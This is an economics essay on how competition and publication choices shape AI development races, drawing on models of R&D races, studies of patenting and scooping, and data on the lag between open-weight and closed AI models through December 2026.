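In the model, the leader does no research because, by assumption, whenever it takes a new step, a follower immediately copies its previous one.

If π is 0.5, Δ is 0.75 and *h* is 0.3, a follower's effort is 0.30 and that of each level firm is 0.62. If the leader unexpectedly publishes enough to bring the follower level, their combined effort rises from 0.30 to 1.23 and their spending increases almost ninefold. The increase is larger than in the two-stage race because the leader was making no effort before it published.

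A lasting increase in openness has a different effect. It raises *h*, so that every future lead is shorter and worth less.

| Copying rate *h* | Effort of each level firm | Follower's effort | Share of time the firms are level | Average total spending | Steps the frontier advances per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 21% | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 33% | 0.15 | 0.40 |
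| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 47% | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| 1.2 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 70% | 0.06 | 0.39 |

Firms work hardest when they are level. Faster copying keeps them level more of the time, but it also makes them work less hard while they are level. Average spending falls by three quarters from the first row to the last, while the frontier moves slightly faster. As in the spillover models, a surprise publication is therefore more likely to intensify the race than a lasting rule of openness.

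### The inverted U and its tests

The model also predicts that innovation across a whole economy can rise with competition up to a point and then fall, forming an upside-down U on a graph. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to get ahead, so most industries stay level, and tougher competition spurs them to innovate. Once competition is strong, one of the level firms soon gets ahead, so most industries consist of a leader and a discouraged follower, and tougher competition reduces innovation.

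Aghion and colleagues found this shape among 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by citations, and competition by how low profit margins were. Patenting peaked where margins were about 5% of sales. Since innovation can itself change margins, they also isolated the changes in competition caused by privatisations, competition rulings and the European single market, and got nearly the same curve.

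They then measured the gap between firms by how far their productivity fell short of the best firm's in their industry. Industries with smaller gaps patented more at every level of competition, and the curve relating patents to competition was steeper for them. This is some of the most direct evidence that firms innovate more when they are close, but it compares whole industries. An industry with many new opportunities could have both more patents and more evenly matched firms. The evidence on how much firms spent on research is weaker. British companies did not have to report research spending until 1990, and in the small sample that reported it, the curve had the same shape but was not statistically significant.

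Studies of American manufacturing did not reproduce the curve. Hashmi's 2013 follow-up, also called *Competition and Innovation*, used exchange rates to isolate changes in competition and found that innovation fell slightly as competition increased. Hashmi showed that a modified version of the model could explain both the British and American results if British firms were closer together technologically than American ones, and found some support for this in the data. Differences between the samples could also explain why the results differed. *Competition & Innovation* (2014) used American patents and productivity growth and found no sign that competition holds innovation back.

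Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, reanalysed the British data and again found an inverted U, but the result was sensitive to the assumption that all industries follow the same curve. An earlier version of the report also questioned whether patent trends are a good measure of innovation.

The idea that closeness matters has held up better than the curve. Gilbert describes a related study in which British industries that kept pace with their American counterparts tended to innovate more after foreign firms entered the market, while those that lagged did not, and sometimes innovated less. This suggests that publishing AI research could make a follower try harder if it brings the follower within reach of the leader, but might not if the follower remains far behind.

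### Scientists who fear being scooped

Academic scientists compete for credit, which goes mostly to whoever publishes first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied this competition among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The biologists deposit their results in a public database that includes objective measures of quality and shows how long each team took from collecting its data to depositing the structure.

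Hill and Stein used the characteristics of each protein to predict how much attention its structure would attract. The most promising proteins drew the most competing teams, and those teams finished sooner and produced worse structures. Any extra difficulty in working on important proteins could explain the worse structures but not the faster work. The pattern was weaker among publicly funded groups whose scientists had less need to publish first. Fear of being scooped therefore seems to have made scientists rush and produce worse work.

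Structural biologists overestimated the penalty for losing a race to publish. In *Scooped!* (2025), Hill and Stein compared teams that had worked on the same structure at the same time. The losers received about a fifth fewer citations than they otherwise would have, but still got roughly 45% of the two papers' combined citations. The structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed expected to lose considerably more. If AI developers make the same mistake, they will race harder than the rewards for being first justify.

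### Which industry AI resembles most

The two-stage race predicts that close rivals push harder, and the British industries with small gaps between firms and the crowded protein projects both fit that prediction. There is much less support for the prediction that leaders work harder than followers. Disk-drive leaders improved their products more slowly than the firms behind them, and drug companies hardly adjusted their budgets in response to each other. Followers in both industries also kept going longer than they would have in a race for a single prize.

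Of these industries, disk drives are the most like frontier AI. Firms sold one generation while developing the next, customers paid extra for the best product, patents mattered little, and anyone could compare the products on a common scale. One commenter on the forum post *Is AI like disk drives* suggests that developers separated by a small gap will compete as if they were level, while a large gap will leave the leader with something like a monopoly. The commenter adds that the line between a small gap and a large one is hard to draw. Disk drive firms whose products had half the density of the leader's were still among the most innovative, so the gap may have to be very wide before followers give up. If so, a publication that helps an AI developer a few months behind the leader will increase that developer's effort by less than the two-stage race implies, because the developer was already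 trying hard.

The comparison with AI is weakest where the number of firms matters. A disk-drive leader with 25 rivals could do little to secure its position. An AI leader with three or four can watch each of them and respond. AI developers also commit money to data centres years in advance, as drug companies do with research programmes, so a rival's publication may change how they use their computers long before it changes how much they spend.

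Rushed work may also be harder to detect in AI than in disk drives. A buyer could easily check how much data a drive held, but the flaws in a hastily tested model may not appear until many people are using it. So even if a closer race did not lead AI developers to spend more, it could lead them to cut testing short, as structural biologists cut short their work on proteins.

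## Which developers publish, and why

AI developers mostly choose what to publish, and they choose knowing roughly how they compare with their competitors. This makes the effects of openness hard to observe. If followers release their models and leaders keep theirs secret, the gap between open and closed models narrows whenever a follower improves, even if no developer has learned anything from another's release. The gap widens when a developer with a strong open model keeps its next one closed, even though no developer has sped up or slowed down.

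### Publishing to hold back a leader

An inventor can patent only something that goes clearly beyond public knowledge, so a follower in a patent race can obstruct the leader by publishing. In the model in *Defensive Publications in an R&D Race* (Bar, 2006), firms do this when they are behind and their rival is close to winning. Publishing sets both firms back and prolongs the race, which gives the follower a chance to catch up.

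For example, suppose a patent requires five steps beyond public knowledge. Firm A has taken four steps, firm B has taken the first two, and each is equally likely to take the next step. A needs one more step and B needs three, so B has a 12.5% chance of winning. If B publishes its two steps, they become public knowledge, so A needs three more steps and B needs five. B's chance rises to 23%, but the average number of further steps the firms take between them before one wins also rises, from 1.75 to 5.3. Because of this delay, publishing is worthwhile only if the follower is patient, and in Bar's model patient firms are more likely to publish.

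Henkel and Pangerl (2008) conducted 56 interviews, covering most of the industrial firms in Germany's main stock index, and found that 70% of the companies published some inventions to stop others from patenting them.

A change in American patent law provides a test of whether companies publish more in fields where they lag. In March 2013, the United States began granting patents to the first inventor to file rather than the first to invent, which put slow filers at a disadvantage. In *Strategic Scientific Disclosure*, Valentine, Zhang and Zheng (2024) compared the fields where a company lagged with its other fields. After the change, companies published 2.5% more scientific papers in their lagging fields relative to the others, and filed fewer patents there. Their rivals' patent applications also failed more often for lack of novelty or for obviousness. The increase in papers came from companies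 with little financial room, and the rest did not change their behaviour significantly.

The effect is small, and the study counted a company as lagging in a field if that field made up an unusually small share of its patents. By that measure IBM lagged in aircraft, even though it wasn't competing with Boeing. The study is better evidence that firms publish what they don't expect to patent than that they publish to overtake a particular leader.

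Who publishes may also affect how others respond. Valentine and colleagues cite work by Zhang on drug companies that disclosed clinical trial results. Other companies were less likely to start trials in the same area if a leader in that area had disclosed the results, and more likely if a laggard had. If AI developers reacted the same way, a publication from a laggard would encourage more research than the same publication from a leader.

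AI developers rarely depend on patents, so few of them can have published for Bar's reason. A follower can still reduce the value of a leader's position by giving away a model that the leader's customers could use instead.

### Sharing while the prize is distant

A leader's willingness to share can change during a race. *Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development* (Erkal and Minehart, 2007) models two firms working through research steps of equal difficulty. The first to finish has the market to itself until the other finishes too. Whichever firm is ahead can share what it knows for a fee, and it does so if sharing raises the firms' combined profit. Sharing saves the follower the cost of repeating the work, but it shortens the time the leader might sell alone.

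Suppose the leader has finished and the follower has one step to go. For each year that the leader refuses to share, the firms together earn the lone seller's profit, *M*, minus the follower's research cost, *c*. If the leader shares, each earns the lower profit *D*. Sharing is therefore worthwhile only if

2D + c > M

The leader gives up less by sharing earlier in the race, because it might not have finished first anyway and can still win after sharing. Suppose the race has two steps, each takes a firm a year on average, *D* is 3, *c* is 1 and the discount rate is 10% a year.

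| Lone seller's annual profit | Leader has taken one step, follower none | Leader has taken both steps, follower one |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | Shares | Shares |
| 8 | Shares | Keeps its findings secret |
| 12 | Keeps its findings secret | Keeps its findings secret |

In the middle row, the firms stop sharing as they approach the market. But if the follower might give up, the leader may instead refuse to share early on, hoping to drive the follower out, and share later, when the follower is too close to the finish to quit.

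AI followers have mostly kept going, so the first pattern should fit them better, and Google's history is consistent with it. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. By 2025 competition was much closer, and Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a Google DeepMind researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

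A larger prize also favours secrecy in Kim and Poggi (2025), *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*. Two firms race to develop a product, either with an existing method or by first searching for a faster one. A firm that finds the faster method can patent and license it, or hide it. Hiding it stops the rival from using it and may also keep the rival searching for it. A rival that knew about the discovery might stop searching and try to finish first with the old method.

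Suppose the old method takes 4.5 years on average to produce the product, while the faster one takes two years to find and one more to produce it. Staying in the race costs each firm 1 a year. A firm that finds the method independently may use it even if its rival has patented it. If only one firm has found the method, its expected profit is as follows.

| Prize | Publishes for free | Patents and licenses | Keeps it secret |
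|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.5 | 24.4 | 24.2 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 81.6 | 82.5 |

The firm prefers licensing if the prize is below 43 and secrecy if it is above. The licence fee rises more slowly than the prize because the rival is paying partly for a shorter race, and the saving from that doesn't grow with the prize. The choice of secrecy also depends on the protection for secret users. If an independent discoverer had only an 80% chance of keeping the right to use the method, the firm would patent it whatever the prize, since it could otherwise lose the method to a rival's patent.

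Both conditions for secrecy hold in AI. The expected prize is enormous, and a developer that discovers a method independently can normally use it. Free publication leaves the firm worse off than licensing at either prize, and with 40% less than it could expect from secrecy. As in Grossman and Shapiro's model, a leader that publishes for free must gain something else from doing so.

### Comparing one's own gain with a rival's

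Outsiders who use an open AI model may fix its faults, extend it, or want to work for the company that made it. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, include these benefits in a model of competition where each lab cares about its position relative to its best rival. In their model, a lab opens its AI model if it gains more from doing so than its best rival does.

The rule's result depends on a lab's position in the race. Suppose lab A has 100 points of progress, B has 97 and C has 80. Any lab that opened its model would gain three points from outsiders, and its rivals would gain the amounts shown here.

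| Lab that opens | Gain to A | Gain to B | Gain to C | Does it choose to open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 10 | No |
| B | 4 | 3 | 8 | No |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | Yes |

If A opened its model, it would gain three points but give B six. If B did, it would gain three but give A four. C would give A only one, because A has little to learn from it, so only C opens its model. A, B and C end up at 101, 99 and 83, which leaves C 18 points behind A instead of 20. All of C's progress comes from outsiders rather than from A or B.

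If a rule made all three labs open their models, they would reach 108, 108 and 101. Total progress would be 40 points instead of the six that voluntary openness produces, and C would be only seven points behind. A would lose its lead, which is why it would not agree to this by itself. (The model holds each lab's own research fixed, so it leaves out any change in effort.)

A longer lead wouldn't give A a reason to open its best model. Even with 130 points, A would lose three points of its lead over B by opening it. But A can release something B already knows without losing any of that lead. If releasing an older model gave C ten points and B nothing, B would remain the best rival at 97, and A would keep whatever it gained from outsiders.

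Google keeps its flagship Gemini models closed and releases smaller ones, called Gemma, for anyone to download. According to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*, Gemma 4 came from the same research and training systems as Gemini 3. Such releases can help developers far behind the frontier a great deal while doing little for those nearest it, so the number of open releases is weak evidence of whether leaders are giving up their advantage.

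### Better models are less likely to be open

Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, examined 86 language models with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and calculated how far each model scored above or below the best open model at the time. A model ten points further ahead, on a 100-point scale, was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. Once Habibi accounted for this lead, a model's score by itself made almost no difference to whether it was open.

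OpenAI, for example, released GPT-2 openly but kept GPT-3 closed when GPT-3 was far ahead of any model that others could download.

The result fits the three-lab example, but it also has a simpler explanation. A company can't charge much for a model that is no better than a free one, so it gives up little revenue by releasing the model openly. The data can't show whether a developer withholds a model because it fears helping its rivals or only because it wants to keep its customers. Habibi also measured the lead over open models, not a developer's rank among all developers. A company could be well ahead of every open model and still trail two closed rivals.

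The figures also show only an association, not what would happen if a particular model gained ten points, because the developers chose which models to open. The sample leaves out models without a score, and the data end early in 2024, before several of the strongest open releases.

If developers tend to close a model when it pulls ahead, the best open model will usually trail the frontier, regardless of how much openness helps followers. This affects how to read any comparison of open and closed models. Leaders also seldom release their best work, so there are few chances to observe how rivals respond when they do.

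### DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) attributes the account to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. By this account, the company now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.

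If a rival would need four months on average to find a method by itself, Commey's formula gives only a 22% chance that it still lacks the method when the six-month embargo ends. A paper delayed this long would still be useful to universities and small companies, but it would do much less to help DeepMind's nearest competitors catch up.

Google DeepMind also had motives besides protecting its methods. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company had also held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Publishing the former would have hurt Google's reputation somewhat, and neither would necessarily have shown a rival how to build a better model.

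The embargo is also some evidence against the idea that followers publish. Google became more secretive even though investors at the time worried that it had lost its early lead to OpenAI, possibly because it was close enough to the lead to expect to win. Its Gemini 3 model outperformed all its rivals late in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), although by August 2026 Google had fallen behind again and some open Chinese models were doing better than its own. The second-placed lab in the three-lab example also keeps its model closed.

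Secrecy may have made it harder for DeepMind to keep its staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the data company Zeki, which tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, DeepMind made 49% of the ten companies' hires in 2022–23 and 18.6% in 2025–26.

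Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules, and its researchers suggested the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. But DeepMind had also moved people from open-ended science to commercial products. Staff told Nolan about low morale, large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. Of those who left in the latest year, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. Both companies keep their best models closed, so people who left mainly to publish would probably have gone elsewhere.

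Recruitment is therefore a plausible reason to publish, though researchers seem to care less about being able to publish than about pay or working at a leading developer. If secrecy does drive some researchers away, it partly defeats its own purpose, because they take much of what they know to their next employer, including the failed experiments that papers leave out.

### What outside evaluators may publish

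Developers also try to control what other people publish about them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control, and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But both companies then sought considerable control over publication, according to two people familiar with the negotiations who spoke to Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to rivals. One proposal would stop an evaluator from working inside two developers at once.

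Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions changed during their talks with outside evaluators. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, writes that both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least 5 October, and that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, while new ones needed its approval until they understood its models. OpenAI said it removed secret details but did not want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could state when OpenAI had made large cuts.

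Anthropic's arrangement with METR was close to what OpenAI described. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where they have to trust METR's judgment.

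METR used this freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Rivals could learn from this that Anthropic might be further along than it had reported, but not how it got there.

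An evaluator can therefore reveal progress while keeping methods secret, which developers would need in order to check that their rivals were slowing down. But a person who knew of past negotiations told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge risk can be the same information a developer regards as a trade secret. A developer could also cite secrecy to remove something embarrassing, and readers would struggle to tell.

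### Why followers give models away

Meta has the clearest commercial reason to release models, because it can profit from them without selling access. It offered its first LLaMA model to researchers in February 2023 under a licence that barred commercial use, then allowed commercial use of Llama 2 that July. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he wanted to build generative AI into every Meta product and did not expect large revenue from LLaMA itself in the near term. Meta's models and apps are complements, meaning that an improvement in one makes the other more valuable. If outsiders improve the models, the apps may improve too.

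Habibi predicts that this motive is strongest for companies of middling importance. A company with few products of its own would rather sell access to its model, while one that owned nearly all the products that could use the model would make most of the improvements itself and gain little from outsiders. Even the largest technology companies seem far from owning that large a share. IBM had the most patent applications on generating language in Habibi's data, but they covered no more than a quarter of the technical fields in which such patents appear.

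In the sample of 86 models, Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to open a model than other companies with a similar lead. This supports the theory, though three companies are a small group to generalise from, and Google and Meta have made different choices about their best models. Meta was also behind the closed leaders when it released Llama 2, so it had the reasons a trailing company has for opening a model. Its release of Muse Spark Open in October 2026 shows that it still sees value in openness, but a better test of the theory would be whether it opened a model that put it clearly ahead of everyone.

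Scarce computing power gives some Chinese developers a different reason to publish. Moonshot couldn't serve everyone who wanted Kimi K3, so by publishing the model it would lose less business to other hosts than a developer with enough computers would. It would also gain users who might build on its later models.

A follower might also release an open model to push down the leader's prices and leave it with less money for research. In the pricing model described earlier, however, an open model affects the leader's price only if it is better than the second-best closed model, and open models have usually trailed several closed ones. Any follower would benefit from a weaker leader, so each also has a reason to let another bear the cost of the release. This motive is more likely to add to the others than to explain a release by itself.

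Government policy may contribute to Chinese developers' openness, but its effect is hard to separate from that of their position in the race. Meta and other Western developers that trail the closed leaders have also released open models, so national policy isn't needed to explain why a follower would. Policy could still explain why so many Chinese companies have made the same choice.

Governments can also change who publishes by rewarding openness, as the EU's AI Act does when it exempts open models from some duties. Mladenovic and colleagues point out that these exemptions apply regardless of a developer's position in the race. If openness brought each of their three labs a saving worth two more points of research, B would gain five points by opening its model and give A four, so it would join C in doing so. A would still keep its model closed, because opening it would gain A five points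 and give B six. A, B and C would end at 105, 104 and 93 points, and A's lead over B would shrink from three points to one.

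## What happened to the gap and the pace among AI developers

At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on one broad index, and further behind on other tests. Followers had stayed within months of the frontier even though it was advancing faster than before. It is hard to know how much publication helped them, because a follower can also train on a leader's outputs, hire its staff, buy more computing power or have good ideas of its own.

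### How to count the months

Raschka gives a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026, counted from the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach Kimi's score. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

The best closed model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 to Kimi's 337, but the calculation doesn't use its score. The lag measures how long ago the best open model's level of capability was first reached. It doesn't predict how long open developers will need to match today's leader.

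The average lag over time is also longer than the lag on release days. If open developers released a new best model every 60 days, each 64 days behind, the lag would grow from 64 to 124 days between releases and average 94. Lags at release have varied widely. By Raschka's count, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December 2026.

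### Why estimates run from three months to ten

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, on an index that combines many benchmarks. In May 2026 it estimated an average of four months for that year so far. This is weak evidence that the gap widened, because the 90% interval around the first estimate ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months and the method had changed from averaging over levels of capability to averaging over days.

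Both estimates count an open model as having caught up once the closed model is no longer clearly better, which favors open models. If the May estimate had required the open model to score higher, the average gap would have been six months instead of four.

The choice of test makes a larger difference. In 2026, open models were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones, whose questions developers mostly can't see. A developer can train a model on problems like those in a public test, which raises the score more than it improves the model's other work. Interconnects presumes that leading Chinese open developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than leading American closed ones, because they want to appear close behind, but it still considers their models strong. Some of the extra lag on private tests may also be measurement error,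 because testers who want to protect their questions often run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which run them slightly worse than the developer would.

The gap also varies by skill. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model that Zhipu released in June 2026, on computer security. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, but only those from almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks against whole networks. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put a newer Zhipu model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The gap may have widened again, since closed models made one of their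 largest jumps in April 2026, after the release of the models that GLM-5.2 matched. But AISI and Epoch AI used different tests.

| Test | Period | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, broad index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, broad index | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
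| AISI, computer security | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, computer security | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, broad index | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

Estimates disagree even about the direction of the trend. On the 17 public and private benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, shows a gap of almost ten months in December 2024 that later narrowed to between two and three and a half months. Much of the disagreement comes from two models that DeepSeek released within four weeks of each other. Its V3 model matched a Claude model that was nearly ten months old, while R1 was only 130 days behind. A trend measured from V3 will therefore tend to fall, whereas the gap at R1 was already small enough to leave little room for a decline.

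### Models that outsiders cannot see

Each of these lags is measured from the day a closed model was released, but its developer had the model before then. Figures that Kaplan published in December 2026 include three models from August, September and November that Anthropic had not released. The November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

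Comparing release dates understates the gap between two developers if the leader holds its models back longer than the follower does. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a follower releases an equally good one in July. The measured lag is three months, but the real lag is six if the follower released its model immediately, or five if it finished in June. Epoch AI names unreleased models as one reason its estimates may be too low. Rivals also can't train on the outputs of an unreleased model, while its owner can already use it for research.

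The lag between open and closed models also depends on which developers choose to release their weights. In Epoch AI's data for May 2026, the top model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro with 159.4 points, and the best open model was Kimi K2.6 with 151.6. Meta's Muse Spark, then closed, had 155.1. If Meta had released its weights that month, the gap would have shrunk from about 8 points to about 4 without any developer learning anything new.

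In the same data, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of each other, roughly half the gap between the top model and the best open one. None of the four companies had released these models' weights, so rivals can stay close without access to each other's weights.

### How followers catch up

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies that spend so much less could remain only months behind, whether through their own inventions, methods copied from leaders, or distillation.

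DeepSeek has invented several techniques that save computing power, but according to the article, followers probably don't invent faster than leaders overall. Developers use most of their computing power for experiments, so those with more computing power have an advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

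Developers can sometimes copy a result without a publication to work from. OpenAI kept the method behind o1, its first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), largely secret in September 2024, yet several developers had reasoning models of their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months, despite limited public information. Learning that something works can be enough to make a rival look for it, as in Angenendt and Ganglmair's model of firms with similar research.

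Followers need time to use a method they've copied. If a new training run takes three months, the leader has three more months to move ahead. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so learning from others doesn't spare them most of the research. Leaders read followers' papers too, and a technique that makes everyone's training twice as efficient doesn't change a ten-fold difference in computing power.

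Researchers also take unpublished knowledge with them when they change jobs. Some have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral, but others have moved from universities and smaller developers to the leading developers. Nobody seems to have measured the net effect on the gap.

Distillation more clearly helps followers, because they can learn from models better than their own and the leader can't. DeepSeek demonstrated this by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on R1's outputs.

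| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 trained on R1's outputs | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| The same, smaller | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| The same, smallest | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation transferred mathematical skill well even to small models, but performance on science questions, which need more knowledge, got worse. Allowing for such losses, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can let a follower get several times as much out of its computing power. If the gain were three-fold, a ten-fold disadvantage in computing power would shrink to about three-fold.

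Distillation requires only the use of the leader's model, not its weights or papers. Leaders sell access to their models, though they can refuse some customers and hold back their most powerful models. Anthropic, which doesn't sell access to Claude in China, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to train on Claude's outputs. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (pieces of text) this way, while about four billion are enough to distil R1. If the accusation is right, part of the gap closed because Anthropic had a product on sale, and keeping its papers and weights secret would not have prevented that.

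### What delayed the copies of GPT-3

The most detailed history of AI developers catching up is about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in a May 2020 paper. OpenAI published the model's design and training settings but not its weights or training code. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* examined nine models, including GPT-3, and the obstacles their developers faced.

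DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 was published. Meta finished the first successful deliberate copy, OPT-175B, after 23 months. The main obstacle to copying GPT-3 was getting enough computing power, followed by finding engineers with the right experience. By the study's estimates, the final training run cost OpenAI $12 million and Meta $1.7 million, partly because Meta used newer chips that were up to six times as efficient. Including experiments and failed attempts, the estimated totals were $49 million for OpenAI and $6 million for Meta.

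Ideas were less of an obstacle for the copiers, partly because OpenAI had published them. Without the GPT-3 paper and an earlier one on how performance improves with scale, the study estimates, another developer would have needed about six more months to make the same discoveries, with a range of one to 18 months. The published training settings probably saved a copier around 8% of its computing costs. Releasing the code would have saved EleutherAI, a largely volunteer group, about two months, but Meta only about two weeks. That difference makes sense because a company with its own engineers could write most of the code anyway. All these estimates are one researcher's judgments, and the ranges are wide.

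Publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped up efforts to replicate it more than donated computing power or free software did. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and staff, but they had not yet realised how useful such a model would be or how reliably larger models would perform better. So for the strongest rivals, the news of OpenAI's progress seems to have mattered more than the details of its method.

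DeepSeek matched the first version of o1 in 130 days, although OpenAI had kept the method secret. DeepMind took seven months to beat a model whose method OpenAI had published. Secrecy is unlikely to be the reason DeepSeek was faster, because by 2024 many more companies had large numbers of chips and were watching OpenAI closely. Catch-up times can be misleading when other conditions have changed.

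### Better algorithms and scarce chips

Computing power may be less of an obstacle than it was. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to models' recent gains in capability. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly said that better training methods can make a model more capable with the same computation or less, according to a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer.

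Followers have also greatly reduced the computation they need. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. xAI's Grok 4, released about six months earlier, scored slightly lower despite using perhaps 86 times as much computation. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and xAI probably used its chips inefficiently, but even a much smaller ratio would mean that good methods can replace a lot of hardware.

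This makes a leader's unpublished methods more valuable to followers. Some proposals would publish algorithms and monitor only the computing clusters big enough to exploit them. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that if a frontier model needs so little computation, clusters too small to be monitored may soon be sufficient. Another commenter, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that a claim about "most" Claude models leaves room for the largest ones to have exceeded 10²⁶. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The experiments that lead to a better method need many chips, even if a single training run may need few.

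Chinese developers are short of computing power. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Earlier that year, Epoch expected export controls and limited chip production to keep the gap in capability from narrowing much for two or three years. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap may be widening. If chips are what these companies lack, American publications would help them less than the size of the gap suggests. If AI also takes over more of the research, a developer with more chips can run more AI researchers, and knowing the leader's methods would make up for less of the difference.

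### What followed DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025 is the clearest case of a follower publishing a model close to the frontier together with much of the method used to train it. In its paper, DeepSeek described how the model tried problems with checkable answers many times and how training reinforced the successful attempts. The company also listed approaches that had failed. It made the weights free to use but did not release the training data or code.

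Other followers moved quickly. Some Chinese companies began developing their own large models only after R1, and many came close to the best open models in about six months. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models at the end of April, and Mistral released Magistral in June. Both companies used versions of GRPO, the training algorithm behind R1. DeepSeek had published GRPO almost a year before R1, so, as with GPT-3, an impressive result seems to have drawn attention to a method that was already available.

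R1 also changed what others published. Several Chinese developers released open models afterwards, and Epoch AI notes that Baidu cited DeepSeek as a reason for abandoning its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5. Open release had started to look like common practice, at least among developers behind the leaders. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept their best models closed.

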